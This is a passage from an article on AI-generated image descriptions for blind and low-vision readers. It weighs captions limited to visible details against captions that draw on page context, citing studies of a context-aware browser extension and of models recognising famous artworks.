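|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sighted, before seeing the image | −0.01 | 0.24 |
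| Sighted, after seeing the image | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The new score is better but still matches readers' judgments only weakly. It also measures whether a caption is relevant, not whether it is true. On a football club's page, the first term could raise the score of a caption that calls any man in a suit "the new general manager".

### The case for visible details only, and the case for context

The main argument for limiting a caption to what the picture shows is that blind readers can't check the caption against the picture and, as MacLeod and colleagues found, tend to believe it. Such a caption also stays true when somebody copies the image to another page, and it fits the guidance that image descriptions should be objective.

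The other position is that identity, place and event are often the reason the picture is on the page. Kreiss and colleagues cite studies in which blind people cared about clothing on shopping sites and about who was pictured on news sites. On this view, software should get such facts from the page, the image's metadata or a search.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, tested a browser extension that uses a web page's text to describe its images. It ranks passages by their position and their CLIP similarity to the image. GPT-4V then picks out words for things visible in the image and writes a description using them. Twelve blind and low-vision people preferred these descriptions to ordinary ones 76% of the time for images the researchers chose, and 67% of the time for images they chose themselves. They liked "Himalayas" instead of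 "mountain range", and names instead of "a man" and "a woman".

In a separate check of 24 images, the added context did not increase the share of inaccurate sentences, and the researchers found no misapplied names, but the sample is too small to rule out occasional mistakes. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel also warn that errors taken from the page may be more believable. One participant trusted the descriptions more because some of the details also appeared on the page, but the software had copied those details from there, so the match was not independent confirmation.

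The arguments for limiting captions to visible details are strongest against guesses, and the arguments for including context mostly concern facts that have a source. A captioner could therefore include a name given on the page but refuse to infer one from a person's suit. However, a sourced name and a guessed name can be identical. An evaluator cannot tell them apart from the image and caption alone, so they also need to know what other information the model received.

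### Names that a model remembers

Famous works of art are a harder case, because a model may recognise them from its training. *CANVAS* (Nagarajan, 2026) had three commercial models describe 50 well-known artworks and counted seven of the 150 descriptions as relying on recognition. One began, "The Last Supper unfolds with Christ and his disciples". The true number is probably a little higher, because GPT-5 Mini's description of the same painting named nobody but mentioned "shocking news at their final meal", which comes from the Bible story. The file names included the titles, so the models may have identified the works from those instead of recognising the pictures.

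For a painting this famous, the identification is almost certainly right. But a model that names works this way could also make a confident mistake about an obscure or misattributed one. A listener would have little warning, because at most 10% of any model's descriptions contained a hedging word such as "seems". Nagarajan recommends taking titles, artists and subjects from the museum's catalogue. This seems right even when the model would have got these details right, because a museum can correct its catalogue and a listener can ask where the information came from. The study did not test whether the descriptions were accurate.

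### A news photograph of two people walking

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's study included an image from a news article about Prince Harry's "protective" gesture towards Meghan Markle. The ordinary description was of a man and a woman walking side by side with serious expressions. The table shows how the status of each further claim would depend on its source.

| Claim | Guessed from the picture | Taken from a source |
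|---|---|---|
| The two people are Harry and Meghan | context hallucination, unless their faces count as common knowledge | supported if the article or photo credit names the people in this picture |
| They are at a particular event | context hallucination, unless a sign or landmark shows it | supported by the photographer's caption |
| The gesture is protective | subjective hallucination | supported as "the article calls the gesture protective" |

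News sites often illustrate articles with old pictures, so an article's date and place may not apply to its photograph. The photographer's own caption is better evidence of when and where the picture was taken, and a search for earlier copies could reveal a mismatch.

Context should not replace the visible details either. The extension named the couple but omitted that they were walking side by side, and two participants found the ordinary description easier to imagine. Another participant suggested combining the two, which would give something like "Prince Harry and Meghan Markle walk side by side, both looking serious".

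### Opinions that belong to somebody

"Protective" is worth including here because the article is about that judgment, and a reader who doesn't know this may not understand why the picture is there. Attributing the judgment to the article also lets the reader disagree with it. But attribution alone doesn't make an opinion useful. If a holiday listing calls a house "jaw-dropping", a blind reader will already have heard this from the listing's text, and repeating it in the caption adds nothing about the picture.

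Software can also repeat an opinion from a page without attributing it. For a photograph of the singer Billie Eilish with her awards, the extension wrote that their golden gleam symbolised "her rise as a global phenomenon". The idea came from the accompanying post, but the description presented it as something the picture showed. Adding a word such as "suggests" only partly solves the problem, because readers can then tell that the statement is an interpretation but not whose it is.

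Readers are most likely to want interpretation in captions of art. Nagarajan cites researchers who argue that subjective language can help blind visitors engage with a work aesthetically, and a museum could attribute such language to a curator. One participant in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked the app about his own clay sculptures to learn how a sighted person would interpret them. A model has no sighted person's reaction to report, but it could predict how viewers would respond and label this as a prediction. Somebody could test that prediction by asking viewers, unlike the claim "this is stylish".
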